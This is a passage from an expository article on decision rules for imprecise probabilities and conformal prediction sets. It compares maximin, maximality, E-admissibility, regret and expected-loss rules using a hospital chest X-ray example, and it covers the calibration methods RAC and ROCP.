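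The crucial condition is that if a rule rejects an option at a later choice, it must also reject the strategy containing that option when every strategy has the same payoffs in the other branches. Γ-maximin breaks this condition in the die example, where it rejects bet A after an odd roll but prefers it before the roll.

Under interval dominance, too, an agent planning in advance can keep an option that it would reject on reaching the choice. Suppose a later choice is between an option worth exactly 1 and one worth between 2 and 3. The rule rejects the first option there. But if the agent has only a 50% chance of reaching that choice, and the other branch is worth between 1 and 3, the two strategies are worth 1 to 2 and 1.5 to 3. These ranges overlap, so an agent planning in advance keeps both. This failure is less harmful because backward induction with interval dominance finds only strategies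 that also pass interval dominance on the complete tree, and it finds every maximal strategy. An agent can therefore use interval dominance to prune the tree and then apply maximality.

These proofs assume that every distribution in the credal set gives every outcome a positive probability. Neither reading of a prediction set meets that assumption, since both include distributions that put all the probability on one member. An agent planning several steps ahead from a prediction set would need to give each outcome a small minimum probability.

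#### A plan can still go wrong

Even under maximality and E-admissibility, an agent needs to remember its plan. Suppose the predicted set is {Normal, Lung Opacity}, and the doctor first decides whether to order testing and, if not, chooses between antibiotics and no action. On the complete tree, both rules accept two strategies: order testing, or decline it and take no action. They reject declining testing and then prescribing antibiotics, because testing is better for both conditions. But once the doctor has declined testing, both rules accept either remaining option, since antibiotics are worth 2 for Normal and 4 for Lung Opacity, while no action is worth 10 and 1. A doctor who treats that choice as a new problem could therefore decline testing and then prescribe antibiotics, which is worse than testing whichever condition is true.

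Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence*, call a rule subtree perfect if the options it permits at the remaining choices do not depend on the larger decision tree. Only rules that rank all options completely, with ties allowed, can have this property, so maximality and E-admissibility lack it. Both do have a weaker property, that every part of an acceptable strategy is acceptable by itself. The doctor who sticks to the plan takes no action, which both rules also permit at the second choice. Under Γ-maximin, sticking to the plan can violate the rule.

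### Does the choice depend on options nobody takes?

Bradley describes a diner who orders chicken, hears that the fish has run out, and switches to steak. This looks unreasonable because the diner was not going to have the fish. The judgement rests on contraction consistency, which requires an acceptable option to remain acceptable when other options are removed from the menu.

Minimax regret violates this requirement for {Normal, Pneumonia}. Suppose a clinic at first forbids sending anyone home untreated and later lifts the ban.

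| Action | Normal | Pneumonia | Largest regret under the ban | Largest regret without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 10 | 0 | Not available | 10 |
| Antibiotics | 2 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Quarantine | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Testing | 4 | 7 | 3 | 6 |

When taking no action is banned, minimax regret selects antibiotics. Lifting the ban changes its choice to testing, even though it doesn't select the newly allowed option. The best available utility for a healthy patient rises from 4 to 10, so the regret of giving that patient antibiotics rises by 6. Maximin selects testing in both cases.

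Defenders of regret-based rules can argue that new options ought to matter, because an agent regrets what it could have done. That is a fair account of the feeling, but this sensitivity to new options is awkward in a system that other people configure, because they could change its recommendations by adding actions it will never take.

E-admissibility satisfies contraction consistency, but Bradley objects that an option can be E-admissible on each of two menus and not when the menus are combined. For example, testing is E-admissible when the only alternative is no action, and also when the only alternative is antibiotics, but not when both are available. Maximality never rules out an option in this way, and Bradley prefers it to E-admissibility partly for that reason.

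A defender of E-admissibility can reply that comparing options in pairs loses information. Different probabilities favour testing in the two comparisons, and no single probability favours it in both. Someone who chooses testing therefore cannot name any view about the patient that makes it the best option. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues show that pairwise comparison can fail to rule out such options even when the agent can randomise, if the credal set does not contain all its limits.

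Troffaes's argument about randomising also favours E-admissibility, because choosing at random between no action and antibiotics beats testing for both conditions. Bradley is not persuaded by arguments of this type. He questions why it should matter to an agent choosing among four actions that one of them would lose to something outside the four. A hospital that would never choose a treatment at random has some reason to agree with him.

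### Is Γ-maximin too cautious?

Peter Walley criticised Γ-maximin as too conservative because it ranks options only by their worst case. An example from Bradley illustrates this with two bets on a coin of unknown bias. The first pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. The second pays a penny for certain, plus £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads. In the worst case, the first bet pays nothing and the second pays a penny, so Γ-maximin selects the second. But if the coin is fair, the first bet is worth 50p and the second about 1.1p.

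Maximality and E-admissibility keep both bets, because the ten-toss bet is better if the coin never lands heads. Minimax regret does best here because it picks the single-toss bet. That choice can cost at most a penny in expectation, while choosing the ten-toss bet can cost about 69p.

#### The axioms behind the rule

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) gives the best-known defence of Γ-maximin. It begins with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, in which one urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls and another holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability distribution can explain this, because black and red in the unknown urn cannot both have a probability below 1/2. The preference can be explained if people use a credal set and value each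 bet by its lowest expected utility.

In their framework, an act assigns a lottery over outcomes to each state of the world. A mixture of two acts follows one of them with a fixed probability and the other otherwise. They consider six axioms for an agent's preferences.

1. **Weak order.** The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
2. **Certainty independence.** The agent prefers f to g exactly when it prefers a mixture of f and h to the same mixture of g and h, for any act h that gives the same lottery in every state.
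3. **Continuity.** If f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture of them is worse than g.
4. **Monotonicity.** If f is at least as good as g in every state, the agent likes f at least as much as g.
5. **Uncertainty aversion.** If the agent is indifferent between f and g, it likes any mixture of them at least as much as either.
6. **Non-degeneracy.** The agent is not indifferent between all acts.

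Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that preferences satisfy the first five axioms exactly when there is a utility function and a closed, convex set C of distributions such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher minimum expected utility over C. The sixth axiom makes C unique.

Expected utility theory has a stronger version of certainty independence, in which h can be any act. Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken it because the stronger version ignores hedging, where one act does well in the states in which another does badly. In the die example, the £6 on tails hedges bet A and reverses the agent's preference between the bets. If an even roll paid £6 whichever way the coin landed, the worst case before the roll would be 3 for bet A and 4 for bet B, and the agent would prefer B both before and after the roll. Seidenfeld's objection and this defence therefore both concern the effect of hedging.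 Someone who thinks it reasonable to value a hedge has to accept that the preference may change once the hedge is gone.

The theorem does not fix the size of C. C represents the agent's preferences, and it need not contain every distribution the evidence allows. If someone is indifferent between betting on black from the unknown urn and betting on black from an urn with 40 black balls out of 100, the lowest probability of black in their C is 0.4. Someone whose C includes every probability from 0 to 1 would rather bet on black from an urn with one black ball out of 100 than from the unknown urn. Both people satisfy the axioms, but only the second is extremely pessimistic.

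Under the certain reading of the prediction set {Pneumonia, COVID-19}, C is the set of all distributions over the two conditions, which is the most pessimistic choice the prediction set permits. The axioms do not require this choice, so they do not by themselves justify applying maximin to a prediction set.

### Should the stakes decide how large the set is?

In a 2013 paper on confidence and decision, Brian Hill proposed that the size of the credal set should depend on what is at stake. Richard Bradley defends a similar view in a 2017 book. The agent has a series of nested credal sets. The small ones reflect everything it is inclined to believe, and the large ones reflect only what it believes with great confidence. The agent uses a larger set for a more serious decision, and applies Γ-maximin or another rule to that set.

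Conformal prediction produces nested sets in much the same way, because lowering α can only add outcomes. Consider the patient with predicted probabilities of 0.85 for pneumonia, 0.13 for COVID-19 and 0.01 for each of the other conditions. If the score threshold is 0.40 at α = 0.20, 0.88 at α = 0.05 and 0.995 at α = 0.01, the prediction set grows from {Pneumonia} to {Pneumonia, COVID-19} and then to all four conditions. Maximin recommends antibiotics at α = 0.20 and testing at the two lower levels. The usual choice of α = 0.05 is a convention, and the hospital would have reason to choose a level based on the stakes.

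The proposal has a theoretical drawback. Multiplying every utility by 100 changes none of the selections in the previous section if the credal set is fixed, but it can change them if the set grows with the stakes. Preferences may then no longer satisfy certainty independence, since mixing two acts with a constant lowers the stakes. Defenders of the proposal think selections should depend on the stakes in this way, because people ask for better evidence before an operation than before buying an umbrella, and they can do so without changing their minds about the facts.

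The coverage guarantee also restricts how the hospital can choose α in practice. Suppose it uses α = 0.01 for frail patients, for whom mistakes are worse, and α = 0.05 for everyone else. Marginal coverage averages over all patients, so the hospital would need a separate threshold for the frail ones, calibrated on at least 99 of them. It also has to choose α before seeing the sets, because the guarantee no longer holds if a doctor adjusts α until the set supports a favourite treatment.

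### What should the agent do when several actions remain?

For {Pneumonia, COVID-19}, E-admissibility leaves antibiotics, quarantine and testing. Isaac Levi proposed choosing among the E-admissible actions by a secondary criterion, and Bradley reports that Levi used Γ-maximin. For this set, Γ-maximin selects testing, which has a worst case of 7. For {Normal, Pneumonia}, it selects antibiotics, which has a worst case of 2, compared with 0 for no action. Testing is excluded for that set because it is not E-admissible.

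Levi's procedure violates contraction consistency, as Seidenfeld pointed out. The clinic's ban on taking no action also shows this. Under the ban, antibiotics and testing are both E-admissible for {Normal, Pneumonia}, and the tie-breaker selects testing. When the clinic lifts the ban, testing stops being E-admissible and the procedure selects antibiotics. This is the opposite of the switch that minimax regret makes. Levi's defenders can justify the switch without appealing to regret. They can say that once the clinic allows taking no action, no probability of pneumonia makes testing the best choice, and that caution should only decide between actions that are best under some probability.

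The agent could instead pick any of the surviving actions. This is harmless if they are equally good, but usually they are not. If antibiotics and quarantine were equally good, a small bonus for antibiotics would rule out quarantine, but quarantine would in fact remain both maximal and E-admissible. Picking at random can also do worse than one of the survivors. If the doctor chooses between antibiotics, quarantine and testing with equal probability, the expected utility is 6.67 for a patient with pneumonia and 7 for one with COVID-19, while always testing gives 7 and 8. An agent that picks arbitrarily should therefore check that no single action is better than its way of picking.

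Bradley concludes that no rule for choosing with a credal set is compelling as a positive recommendation. He would use maximality only to reject actions, and he accepts that some of the remaining actions may still be poor choices, as the ten-toss bet is. On this view, an agent can suspend judgement about which remaining action is better. Huntley and Troffaes work through the newspaper example with a credal set that mixes a forecast-based distribution with a 10% allowance for error. They find that the walker should buy the newspaper if it costs less than 0.58 and should not if it costs more than 1.58. Between those prices, maximality permits either choice. With precise probabilities, there would be a single cutoff price of 1.2.

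An agent that suspends judgement still has to act, unless it can pass the case to someone else. While a doctor is undecided between antibiotics and quarantine, the patient gets neither, and taking no action is the one option that all the rules reject for {Pneumonia, COVID-19}.

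## Is the worst case over the set the right thing to guard against?

Another way to choose between rules is to start from what the agent wants, consider every distribution that the coverage guarantee allows, and find the rule that does best under the least favourable one. Two groups of researchers have done this for prediction sets and arrived at different rules.

Kiyani and colleagues consider an agent that wants a floor on its utility that holds with probability at least 1−α, and conclude that it should use maximin over the set. Tao Wang and Edgar Dobriban, in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, consider an agent that wants a low expected loss, and conclude that it must also consider outcomes outside the set. The first agent accepts that the remaining α of cases may go badly, however large the loss, while the second counts a rare disaster in proportion to its size.

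### Value at risk and utility certificates

An action's value at risk, a measure used in finance, is the largest utility that the action reaches with probability at least 1−α. Take the patient with a 0.85 probability of pneumonia, 0.13 of COVID-19 and 0.01 of each other condition, and suppose the doctor knows that these probabilities are correct.

| Action | Expected utility | Value at risk, α = 0.05 | Value at risk, α = 0.20 |
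|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| Antibiotics | 8.95 | 3 | 10 |
| Quarantine | 3.91 | 3 | 3 |
| Testing | 7.13 | 7 | 7 |

Antibiotics have the highest expected utility, but there is a 15% chance that their utility is 4 or less. A doctor who tolerates only a 5% chance of a utility that low would order testing instead, while one who tolerates 20% would prescribe antibiotics.

In practice the doctor does not know each patient's probabilities, so Kiyani and colleagues average over patients, as conformal prediction does for coverage. The doctor's policy gives each patient an action a(x) and a utility certificate ν(x), which is a level that the utility should reach. The policy is valid if

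Pr[u(a(X),Y) ≥ ν(X)] ≥ 1−α.

A certificate of 0 for everyone would always be valid under the X-ray utilities, so the agent also wants the average certificate to be as high as possible.

Prediction sets provide valid certificates almost for free. If the certificate is the action's worst utility over C(x), the utility reaches it whenever the true outcome is in C(x), so

Pr[utility ≥ certificate] ≥ Pr[Y ∈ C(X)] ≥ 1−α.

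This works for any action. With the set {Pneumonia, COVID-19}, the certificate is 3 for antibiotics and 7 for testing. Maximin picks the action with the highest certificate. A certificate can also hold when the set omits the true condition. If this patient turns out to have lung opacity, testing is worth 10, which is still above its certificate of 7.

### Is maximin the best rule for this agent?

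Suppose the doctor knows only the prediction sets and that they have marginal coverage. Kiyani and colleagues prove that, for α below 0.5, maximin gives the highest average certificate under the worst distribution that coverage allows.

1. **No policy can secure more than the lowest maximin value among the sets.** For any X-ray x, there is an allowed distribution in which every patient has that X-ray and the true condition is always the member of C(x) for which the policy's action is worst. Coverage is then 100%, and the utility always equals the action's worst utility over C(x). No valid certificate can be higher than that.
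2. **Maximin secures at least this much.** Its worst utility over each set is a valid certificate under every allowed distribution, and no certificate is below the lowest one.

Neither step uses the condition that α is below 0.5.

The result is weaker than it sounds, because the worst distribution involves only one X-ray. Suppose the set for one X-ray contains all four conditions. Its maximin value is 4, so no policy can guarantee more than 4. But a doctor who ignores the sets and tests everyone also guarantees 4, because testing is always worth at least 4. By the minimax criterion, this doctor does as well as one who uses maximin.

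A better argument for maximin is that it gives each patient the highest certificate their set supports, whatever the actual mix of patients. A patient whose set is {Pneumonia} gets a certificate of 10 under maximin but only 7 from the doctor who tests everyone.

### Could the agent do better without sets?

Kiyani and colleagues prove that, for this objective, there is always a prediction set for which maximin does as well as any policy a doctor could choose knowing the whole distribution of X-rays and conditions. They prove this by turning the certificates back into a set.

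Any valid policy, with action a(x) and certificate ν(x), defines a set C(x) of the outcomes for which a(x) has utility at least ν(x). The true outcome is in C(x) exactly when the certificate holds, so the sets have coverage of at least 1−α. Maximin over C(x) also guarantees at least ν(x), because a(x) achieves that for every outcome in the set. If C(x) is empty, Kiyani and colleagues replace it with a single outcome for which some action has the highest utility in the whole table, which cannot reduce coverage.

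The conversion can improve a policy. Suppose the doctor prescribes antibiotics with a certificate of 3. Antibiotics are worth at least 3 for pneumonia, COVID-19 and lung opacity, so the set contains those three conditions. Maximin over that set picks testing, which raises the certificate from 3 to 7.

Andrews and Chen (2025), in *Certified Decisions*, independently proved a similar result for an analyst who estimates an unknown quantity, such as the effect of a job training programme, then recommends an action and gives an upper bound on its loss. For any valid bound, the analyst can find a confidence set such that minimising the worst-case loss over it gives a bound at least as tight, whatever the data turn out to be. *Policy Learning with Confidence* (2025) notes that the two results are similar, and credits Charles Manski with suggesting in 2021 that people might base decisions on confidence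 sets.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable set exists, but which set is suitable depends on the utilities. If a hospital builds its sets from a classifier's probabilities alone, maximin over those sets still gives valid certificates, though their average may be well below the best attainable.

#### A loophole in the average

Maximising the average certificate can also have perverse results. Suppose 95 out of 100 X-rays reveal the condition with certainty and the other five reveal nothing. The doctor could give the 95 patients certificates of 10, then test the other five and give them certificates of 4, for an average of 9.7. But because the requirement allows 5% of certificates to fail, the doctor could give the last five patients certificates of 10 as well. The average would rise to 10 and the policy would still be valid.

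The matching prediction set for those five patients could be {Normal}, since taking no action is worth 10 for a healthy patient. Under maximin, the doctor would then send them home untreated. The objective rewards the doctor for the most optimistic certificates when the X-ray is uninformative.

Kiyani and colleagues note that their results extend to guarantees within groups that are chosen in advance and may overlap. If the hospital can identify uninformative X-rays and treat them as a group, 95% of the certificates in that group must hold, which largely closes the loophole.

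### What changes if the agent minimises expected loss?

Wang and Dobriban replace the certificate with expected loss. To derive their rule, they assume that coverage holds for each X-ray separately (conditional coverage).

Let S be one patient's set. Write in(a) for the largest loss of action a inside S and out(a) for its largest loss outside S. If the true condition lies outside S with probability q, the expected loss is at most

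(1−q) × in(a) + q × out(a) = in(a) + q × (out(a) − in(a)).

Coverage allows any q from 0 to α. If the worst loss outside S is greater than the worst loss inside it, the expression is highest at q = α. Otherwise it is highest at q = 0. The worst-case expected loss is therefore

in(a) + α × max(out(a) − in(a), 0).

For each action, the agent takes the worst loss inside the set and, if the worst loss outside it is higher, adds α times the difference. It then chooses the action with the lowest total.

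This is Γ-maximin on the 1−α reading of the set, which allows the same distributions. Utility here is a constant minus loss, so minimising the highest expected loss also maximises the lowest expected utility. If α is 0, the second term vanishes and the rule becomes maximin over the set. Both groups thus recommend a form of Γ-maximin, but the agent in Kiyani and colleagues' version is not certain that the set contains the truth. It leaves out the cases where the truth is outside the set because its objective allows a fraction α of the certificates to fail.

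### Where do the two rules disagree?

Wang and Dobriban use two loss tables for the X-ray problem. In the milder one, each loss is 10 minus the earlier utility. In the harsher one, the losses from leaving a sick patient untreated or giving the wrong treatment are ten times as large. Where the two tables differ, the milder loss comes first.

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Testing |
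|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Pneumonia | 10 / 100 | 0 | 7 / 70 | 3 |
| COVID-19 | 10 / 100 | 7 / 70 | 0 | 2 |
| Lung Opacity | 9 / 90 | 6 / 60 | 6 / 60 | 0 |

Suppose the prediction set is {Normal}. Under the harsher table, taking no action has a loss of 0 if the true label is in the set and up to 100 if it isn't, so its worst-case expected loss is 100α. Testing has a loss of 6 if the label is in the set and at most 3 if it isn't, so its worst-case expected loss is 6 for every α. Antibiotics and quarantine have losses of at least 8. The agent should take no action if α is below 0.06 and order testing if α is above 0.06.

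With the milder table, the loss from taking no action is 10α and the switch comes at α = 0.6, far above any level a hospital would use. Maximin over the set never switches under either table, because it compares a loss of 0 with a loss of 6 and leaves out everything outside the set.

At the conventional α = 0.05, the two rules agree on {Normal} even under the harsher table, since 5 is less than 6. They would disagree if the loss from leaving pneumonia untreated were 1,000, because the threshold would then be 0.006. The other single-condition sets have different thresholds.

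| Prediction set | Maximin over the set | Switch to testing, milder table | Switch to testing, harsher table |
|---|---|---|---|
| {Normal} | No action | α = 0.6 | α = 0.06 |
| {Pneumonia} | Antibiotics | α = 0.6 | α ≈ 0.045 |
| {COVID-19} | Quarantine | α = 0.5 | α ≈ 0.030 |
| {Lung Opacity} | Testing | Already testing | Already testing |

Under the expected-loss rule, with the harsher table and α = 0.05, patients whose set is {Pneumonia} or {COVID-19} get tested, while those whose set is {Normal} go home, because the loss from an unneeded test is 6 for a healthy patient but only 3 for one with pneumonia and 2 for one with COVID-19.

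Both rules choose testing under both tables whenever the set contains two or more conditions. They therefore disagree only when the set contains a single condition, which is when the prediction looks most certain.

#### The level also determines the set

These thresholds apply when the set stays fixed as α changes, but in practice changing α can also change the set. Suppose a patient's set is {Normal} at α = 0.10 and α = 0.05, and {Normal, Pneumonia} at α = 0.01. Under the harsher table, the expected-loss rule recommends the following.

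| α | Set | No action costs | Testing costs | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | {Normal} | 10 | 6 | Testing |
| 0.05 | {Normal} | 5 | 6 | No action |
| 0.01 | {Normal, Pneumonia} | 100 | 6 | Testing |

The recommendation changes twice although nothing about the patient has changed. At α = 0.01, the rule allows for a probability of pneumonia as high as 1. But if the coverage guarantee also holds for this patient at α = 0.05, the probability of any illness is at most 5%, and the expected loss from taking no action is at most 5. An agent that uses only the set for α = 0.01 ignores this bound.

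### Does it matter how bad the worst cases are?

The main objection to value at risk is that it ignores the size of the losses in the worst α of cases. When the prediction set is {Normal}, taking no action has a utility certificate of 10 whether the loss from untreated pneumonia is 10, 100 or a million. Wang and Dobriban call maximin over the set brittle for this reason.

A defender can reply that the agent should choose a smaller α when the stakes are higher, as Hill proposes. This is reasonable, but value at risk does not determine how small α should be. The expected-loss rule makes the trade-off explicit by comparing the loss from a test with α times the loss from a disaster.

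Maximin needs less information about utilities, because its choice from a given set depends only on how the agent ranks the combinations of action and outcome. A hospital can agree that leaving pneumonia untreated is worse than an unnecessary test without agreeing on how many times worse. The expected-loss rule needs that number, and changing it from 10 to 100 moves the threshold for {Normal} from 0.6 to 0.06. If nobody can defend either figure, the extra precision may not be worth much. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge that utilities can be hard to specify and suggest methods based only on preferences as future work.

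#### When a certificate also limits expected loss

A certificate does tell an agent something about expected loss if there is a limit to how bad the outcome can be. Andrews and Chen consider someone who receives a recommended action with an upper bound on its loss, and who can fall back on a safe action with a known cost C. Losses are on a scale from 0 to 1. If this person follows the recommendation only when the bound is at most C, their expected loss is at most

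C + α(1−C).

When the bound holds, the loss is at most C. The bound fails with probability at most α, and even then the loss cannot exceed 1.

In the X-ray example, testing can serve as the safe action because its loss is never more than 6. At α = 0.05, the expected loss from relying on certificates is at most 6 + 0.05 × 4 = 6.2 under the milder table, where the largest loss is 10, and at most 6 + 0.05 × 94 = 10.7 under the harsher table, where the largest loss is 100. So a doctor who cares about expected loss gives up little by relying on certificates if the losses are mild, but could give up a lot if they are severe.

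#### Guarantees that depend on severity

When losses have no upper limit, the agent needs a different kind of guarantee. Andrews and Chen describe one in which the loss divided by its stated bound must average at most 1. A loss of ten times the bound can then occur at most 10% of the time, and a loss of a hundred times the bound at most 1% of the time.

*Fuzzy Prediction Sets* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) connects this kind of guarantee to conformal prediction. A fuzzy prediction set gives each outcome a number called an e-value, and the e-value of the true outcome must average at most 1. An e-value of 20 excludes an outcome at level 1/20 = 0.05, and an e-value of 100 excludes it at level 0.01, so different outcomes can be excluded at different levels. An ordinary prediction set at α = 0.05 is the special case where every e-value is either 0 or 20.

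The agent bounds an action's loss by dividing the loss under each outcome by that outcome's e-value and taking the largest result. The ratio of the actual loss to this bound is never more than the true outcome's e-value, so the ratio is at most 1 on average.

Suppose an X-ray gives Normal an e-value of 0.8 and each other condition an e-value of 20. Under the harsher table, the bound is 100/20 = 5 for taking no action and 6/0.8 = 7.5 for testing, so the agent takes no action. If the e-value of pneumonia were 10, the bound for no action would rise to 10 and the agent would order testing. The choice depends on both how bad an outcome would be and how strong the evidence is against the condition that would cause it. The guarantee still holds only on average over patients.

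### What does marginal coverage support?

Wang and Dobriban describe conditional coverage as an idealisation that lets them derive a simple rule. They then apply the rule to sets with marginal coverage and argue from experiments that it still improves decisions.

The assumption can matter a great deal for some patients. In the first section's hospital, coverage was only 68% for patients who needed the bedside machine. Suppose that bedside patients whose set is {Normal} have some other condition 32% of the time. Under the harsher table, the average loss from sending them home could be as high as 32. The rule would use a figure of 5 and recommend no action, although the loss from testing is at most 6. Up to 32% of the certificates for bedside patients could also fail.

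Marginal coverage still lets us bound the average loss over all patients. For each patient, let in(x) be the chosen action's worst loss over the set, and let excess(x) be how much greater its worst loss outside the set is, or 0 if it is not greater. The patient's loss is at most in(x) if the set contains the true condition, and at most in(x) + excess(x) if it does not.

With conditional coverage, every patient has at most a probability α of the second case, so

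average loss ≤ average of in(x) + α × average of excess(x).

With only marginal coverage, the sets that omit the truth could all belong to the patients with the largest excess. The bound becomes

average loss ≤ average of in(x) + α × largest excess(x).

To see how much this changes, suppose that of 1,000 patients, 600 have the set {Normal}, 200 have {Pneumonia} and 200 have {Pneumonia, COVID-19}. With α = 0.05 and the harsher table, the bounds for three policies are as follows.

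| Policy | Average of in(x) | Bound with conditional coverage | Bound with marginal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin over the set | 0.60 | 4.33 | 5.60 |
| Expected-loss rule | 1.20 | 4.26 | 6.20 |
| Test everyone | 4.80 | 4.86 | 4.95 |

With conditional coverage, the expected-loss rule has the lowest bound and testing everyone has the highest, but the order reverses with marginal coverage.

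This happens because the expected-loss rule treats each patient separately. The first two policies both send home the 600 patients whose set is {Normal}. In the worst case, all 50 sets that omit the truth are among these patients, and each adds a loss of 100, which raises the average loss by 5. Testing the patients whose set is {Pneumonia} then does not reduce the worst-case loss, but it adds a loss of 3 for each of them who has pneumonia. The best action for one patient therefore depends on what the hospital does with the others.

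These are worst cases, and real errors are unlikely to affect only the patients they would harm most. A hospital that has checked coverage in many groups could reasonably give more weight to the bounds with conditional coverage.

Marginal coverage alone gives no useful guarantee for an individual patient, because the set for a particular X-ray could omit the true condition every time. The only certain bound on an action's loss is then its worst loss over all four conditions, which under the harsher table is 100 for no action, 70 for antibiotics or quarantine, and 6 for testing. A doctor who wanted a guarantee for each patient and assumed only marginal coverage would test everyone without using the prediction sets.

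## How should a set be built if it will be used to choose an action?

Split conformal prediction works with any score, so a hospital can decide what kind of sets it wants. Statisticians usually pick a score that keeps the sets small, which makes them easier to read but does not always support better actions.

Suppose a model assigns an X-ray probabilities of 84% for pneumonia, 7% for a normal lung, 5% for COVID-19 and 4% for lung opacity, and the hospital wants a set with a probability of at least 90%. The smallest such set is {Normal, Pneumonia}, which has a probability of 91%. Testing gives the best guarantee over that set, which is 4. The larger set {Pneumonia, COVID-19, Lung Opacity} has a probability of 93%, and testing guarantees 7 over it. The larger set is therefore more likely to contain the true diagnosis, and its guarantee is better because it excludes Normal, for which testing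 is worth only 4.

Kiyani and colleagues' risk-averse calibration (RAC) builds sets for an agent that chooses by maximin and wants the highest average utility certificate. Risk-optimal conformal prediction (ROCP), which Wang and Dobriban introduce in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, builds them for an agent that wants low expected loss.

### Risk-averse calibration, step by step

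Marginal coverage is an average over patients, so a method can give some patients more coverage than others. RAC varies coverage in this way to raise the average certificate. The first three of its four steps treat the model's probabilities as correct.

1. For a patient x and a coverage level t, find the largest utility that each action reaches with probability at least t. The highest of these is θ(x,t), the best guarantee at coverage t. The action that provides it is a(x,t).
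2. Put into the set C(x,t) every outcome for which a(x,t) is worth at least θ(x,t).
3. Choose a number β, and give each patient the coverage t that maximises θ(x,t) + βt.
4. Use labelled cases to find the smallest β for which the sets contain the truth often enough.

No other set with coverage t can give a better guarantee than C(x,t). If a set contains the true outcome with probability at least t, then any action yields at least its worst utility over the set with probability at least t. That worst utility therefore cannot exceed θ(x,t).

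#### One patient

Suppose the model assigns 0.90 to Normal, 0.06 to Pneumonia, 0.03 to COVID-19 and 0.01 to Lung Opacity. The four actions can guarantee the following utilities.

| Action | Guarantee at coverage 0.90 | Guarantee at full coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 10 | 0 |
| Antibiotics | 2 | 2 |
| Quarantine | 2 | 2 |
| Testing | 4 | 4 |

At coverage 0.90, the best choice is to do nothing, which guarantees a value of 10 on the set {Normal}. A set with higher coverage must include at least one condition for which doing nothing is worth 0 or 1. Testing is then the best choice. It is worth at least 4 for each of the four conditions, so the set contains all of them and the guarantee is 4.

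The third step compares 10 + 0.90β with 4 + β. The second is larger when 0.10β > 6, so the method moves this patient to full coverage once β exceeds 60. We can think of β as the amount of utility the hospital will give up per unit of coverage. Raising this patient's coverage from 0.90 to 1 lowers utility by 6 points, which is 60 points per unit.

#### Dividing coverage among patients

For the earlier patient with a 0.85 probability of pneumonia and a 0.13 probability of COVID-19, extra coverage is cheaper at first.

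| Coverage | Guarantee | Action | Set | Price of this step per unit of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 10 | Antibiotics | {Pneumonia} | – |
| 0.99 | 7 | Testing | {Pneumonia, COVID-19, Lung Opacity} | 21 |
| 1 | 4 | Testing | All four | 300 |

If 40% of a hospital's patients are like the first one and 60% are like the second, a β between 21 and 60 gives the first kind 90% coverage and the second kind 99%. Average coverage is then 95.4%, which satisfies α = 0.05, and the average certificate is 8.2. If the hospital insisted on 95% coverage for every patient, it would have to test everyone, and the average certificate would fall to 5.8.

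To reach the higher average, RAC sends home everyone in the first group, although one in ten of them is ill. It accepts errors where avoiding them would reduce utility the most per unit of coverage, but a doctor might not accept them there.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that a single β is enough to divide coverage optimally if the features vary continuously. Two coverage levels can tie for some patients at a given β, so the researchers add a little random noise to the probabilities to break ties.

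#### Calibrating β

A real hospital has only a model's estimates, so it needs labelled calibration cases to set β. The new patient's condition is also unknown, so RAC tries each possible condition y in turn. It adds the new patient, labelled y, to the n calibration cases. It then finds the smallest β for which at least a fraction 1−α of these n+1 cases have sets that contain their labels. It keeps y if the new patient's set at that β contains y.

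Suppose there are 99 calibration X-rays and one new X-ray, from the patient with a 0.90 probability of a normal lung. With α = 0.05, 95 of the 100 sets must contain the true diagnosis. As β rises, the number of calibration sets containing the true diagnosis first reaches 94 at β = 50 and 95 at β = 70.

- If the candidate is Normal, the patient's set contains it at β = 50. This makes 95, so RAC keeps Normal.
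- If the candidate is Pneumonia, the patient's set omits it until β passes 60. The set then grows to all four conditions, which makes 95, so RAC keeps Pneumonia. The same is true of COVID-19 and Lung Opacity.

The final set contains all four conditions, and maximin selects testing. If the calibration sets had reached 95 at β = 55 instead, RAC would have stopped there for Pneumonia and rejected it. The final set would then be {Normal}, and the patient would go home.

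The coverage guarantee again comes from exchangeability. When the candidate is the true condition, β does not depend on the order of the n+1 cases, so the new patient is no more likely than any of the other n to have a set that misses the true condition.

This holds however poor the model is, but a poorer model will give lower certificates. Calibrating one number also cannot fix a bad division of coverage across patients. If the model is overconfident about X-rays from the bedside machine, those patients will have less coverage than the calculation assumes. Raising β restores the overall average coverage but may not help them.

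### Why the best sets need not be nested

With ordinary conformal prediction, lowering α can only add outcomes to a set. The sets that maximise the average certificate can also lose outcomes when α is lowered, because the change in coverage may change the action, and the set depends on the action.

Suppose a hospital's model is confident about 95% of patients, giving Normal a probability of 0.97 and each other condition 0.01. It is very unsure about the remaining 5%, giving Normal 0.30, Pneumonia 0.25, COVID-19 0.25 and Lung Opacity 0.20. Adding coverage for a confident case loses 200 points per unit, so the method adds coverage to the unsure cases first. The sets for the unsure cases change as follows.

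| α | β | Set for an unsure case | Action | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | Below 7.5 | {Normal} | No action | 93.65% |
| 0.05 | 7.5 to 10 | {Pneumonia, COVID-19, Lung Opacity} | Testing | 95.65% |
| 0.03 | 10 to 200 | All four | Testing | 97.15% |

When α falls from 0.07 to 0.05, the set loses Normal. No method that thresholds a fixed score could produce this sequence.

Thresholding is the right method for minimizing average set size. Each outcome adds one to the size of a set, whatever else the set contains, so it is best to include the outcomes whose probability is above some cutoff. But an outcome's effect on the guarantee depends on the other outcomes in the set. Adding lung opacity to {Pneumonia} lowers the guarantee from 10 to 7, while adding it to {Pneumonia, COVID-19} leaves the guarantee unchanged.

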